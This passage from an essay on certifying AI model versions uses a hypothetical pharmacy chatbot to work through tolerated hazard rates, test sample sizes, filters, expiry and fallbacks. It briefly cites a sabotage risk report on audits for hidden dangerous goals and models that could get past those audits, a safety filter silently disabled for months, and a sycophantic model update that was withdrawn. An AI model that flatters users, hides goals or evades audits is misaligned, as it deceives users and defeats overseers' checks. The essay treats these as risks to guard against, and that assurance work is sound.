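The worst hazard is a dose large enough to kill. The pharmacists will tolerate this in at most one in 50 million conversations, or about once in 70 years at the current volume. To support that rate with the same judge, the pharmacy would need about 167 million clean test conversations. These would cost more than $3 million, and the pharmacy's customers would take 228 years to have that many real ones. The bigger obstacle is that nobody could write 167 million realistic and independent test conversations, or be sure that the judge recognised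 every kind of fatal answer.

Suppose the pharmacy tests 10,000 ordinary English conversations instead and finds no fatal advice. The rate could still be as high as one in 3,000, which would mean 60 fatal answers over the life of the certificate.

A separate program could block any answer that gives more than the maximum dose on the medicine's label. If it blocked all 30,000 excessive doses in a test, its failure rate would be at most about one in 10,000. If the model and the program failed independently, a fatal answer would reach a customer at most once in 30 million conversations. That still misses the target. The failures also probably would not be independent, because an oddly worded answer might be more likely both to contain a mistake and to get past the program.

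The pharmacy therefore has to exclude the use. Customers choose their medicine from a menu before they can type a question. If the medicine is dangerous in overdose, they see a pharmacist's telephone number instead of the assistant. The excluded medicines have to include paracetamol, a very common painkiller that can destroy the liver in overdose, so the assistant can no longer give some of its most useful answers. A customer could still choose one medicine and ask about another, so the certificate has to state this risk and name the senior pharmacist who accepted it.

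| Hazard | Tolerated rate | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a double dose after a missed one | 1 in 3,000 questions about missed doses | 10,000 clean tests, with a judge that catches 90% | Permit |
| Answers a customer who writes in Portuguese | 1 in 1,000 such conversations | 3,000 messages, all sent to a pharmacist | Permit the service with the filter |
| Gives a fatal dose | 1 in 50 million conversations | Tests support only 1 in 3,000 | Exclude dangerous medicines and record the remaining risk |

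A certificate that covers more hazards needs more tests for each, just as a canary release needs a larger sample when it tracks more metrics. To be 95% confident that all 12 limits hold, the pharmacy replaces the 3 in the rule of three with −ln(0.05/12), or about 5.5. This raises the number of tests for missed doses from 10,000 to about 18,300.

A has already been used for months, but not with the menu or the language filter. The pharmacy therefore starts by giving it to 5% of customers, or 100 conversations a day, and has a pharmacist read every conversation. If nothing goes wrong, the pharmacy extends it to a quarter of customers for three days and then to everyone. This gradual rollout can reveal a broken menu or a filter that is switched off, but it includes far too few conversations to add much to the evidence about rare mistakes.

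### Expiry and revocation

A certificate should expire because its evidence goes out of date. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as covering a fixed period, after which someone has to reassess the system. DeepMind's reviewers wanted its case to state how long it would remain valid and what behaviour would invalidate it. Ninety days is a reasonable initial period for the pharmacy, since it can repeat the main tests for a few hundred dollars.

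Some discoveries should prompt a review of the certificate before it expires. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* ends with a table that a certificate could imitate. The table lists each claim that the argument depends on, along with events that would undermine it. For example, the report relies on audits to find dangerous goals, and that reliance would be in doubt if an experiment showed that a model of similar ability could get past the full set of audit methods. The report focuses on Opus 4, and Anthropic judged that it also covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

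The pharmacy's table would be shorter. It would list four events that suspend the certificate: a pharmacist confirms one fatal answer, the language filter stops working, engineers change the prompt or a tool, or someone finds a serious new flaw in a version with the same base model. After a suspension, someone has to repeat the affected tests before the certificate applies again.

A safeguard can fail without anyone noticing, as Anthropic discovered in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a setting had disabled these filters on the platforms where contractors rate the company's models. The setting had also disabled the logging that would have revealed the problem. The gap lasted 11 months and covered about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its February assessment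 of the risk from "very low" to "low". Testing the weights would not have found the problem, because no change to them had caused it. A certificate that relies on a filter therefore needs a regular check that the filter is on, such as a daily test message that the filter should block.

### Who signs

The people who want the old version back should not decide whether the evidence is good enough. At the pharmacy, an engineer could sign for the version's identity and a senior pharmacist for the tolerated rates. A reviewer from outside the product team should check the tests and have the power to refuse the certificate.

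Outside reviewers find problems that a company has missed, as METR did with Anthropic's survey, but they need time. DeepMind's reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on one round. They spent much of that time reconstructing information that DeepMind had not published, so a reviewer with full access might finish sooner. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes several levels of assurance, which would let a company match the depth of a review to the danger. It also considers the risks of having companies pay their own auditors. A pharmacy chain could not fund four person-months of review every 90 days, so it might have an outsider review the method once a year and spot-check the results.

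The pharmacy also depends on information from the company that built its model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model that they could build into their own, but that developers of the most advanced models do not currently provide one. Without a safety case from the developer, the pharmacy may not know which versions share the same training data.

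### When there is no time

A company should certify a fallback version in advance, because nobody can complete all 11 items while customers are receiving dangerous answers. During an incident, it only has to confirm the files' identity, check the service around them and run the test for the new flaw. It can switch at once and run that test afterwards, as the earlier calculations for an uncertain rollback suggested.

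Whenever someone finds a new kind of flaw in the current version, the company should test the fallback for it too, even if it plans to repair the current version without a rollback. It should do the same when another company reports a serious flaw. After OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in April 2025, any company with a chat assistant could have tested both its current version and its fallback for flattery. If the fallback fails, the company can choose another one before it needs to roll back.

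Checking the pharmacy's fallback for one new flaw a month would cost $2,400 a year at $200 a test, plus the pharmacists' time. The company could also permanently send 1% of conversations to the fallback. That is only 20 conversations a day, but the company would soon notice if the old version could no longer use a renamed tool. When a newer version has served long enough and passed the same checks, it can become the fallback before the old certificate expires.

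If a company has no certified fallback, or finds that the fallback also has the new flaw, it can issue an emergency certificate that lasts perhaps 72 hours, marks each unfinished item "not tested" and excludes the most dangerous uses. EASA similarly let affected aircraft fly to a workshop but not carry passengers. The company should have to complete some of the missing items before extending the certificate.

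### Do certificates create false confidence?

Feakins and colleagues use the safety engineers' term "paper safety" for a document that merely approves a decision somebody has already made. They warn that AI companies may produce such documents if they write safety cases only at the end of development. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues see two newer causes. Companies are under pressure to decide quickly, and AI can now write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands.

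Numbers can make this worse. *Defeater Cards* (2026) cautions that people can manipulate measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. The pharmacy's "one in 3,000" depends on realistic test conversations and an honest estimate of what the judge misses. A manager could get a better number by choosing easier conversations. The certificate should therefore include the test conversations and the judge's results, and should not combine its separate limits into one overall safety score.

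One remedy, recommended by Clymer and colleagues, is to pay outside experts to write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and to review it alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) seeks much the same benefit within a single safety case by having its writers look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the case, and develop counterarguments. *Defeater Cards* adds that anyone who dismisses a doubt should record why, so that a later reviewer can check the reasoning. At the pharmacy, the record would then have given "no customer has complained in Portuguese" as the reason for skipping the Portuguese test, and a reviewer could have seen how weak that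 reason was.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues would also test whether the person who makes the decision can explain the argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and state what they do not understand. The pharmacy could ask its signatory to write down the expected result of each test before seeing the actual result, and anyone whose predictions are repeatedly wrong should not sign.

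These measures reduce the danger of false confidence without removing it, because a busy manager may read only the signature. But companies already restore old versions because somebody calls them known good, often with no written evidence. A certificate with "fatal doses: not supported by testing" on its first page gives that manager a better chance of noticing the problem. A company that would hide that line, or approve the use anyway, would be safer without the certificate.
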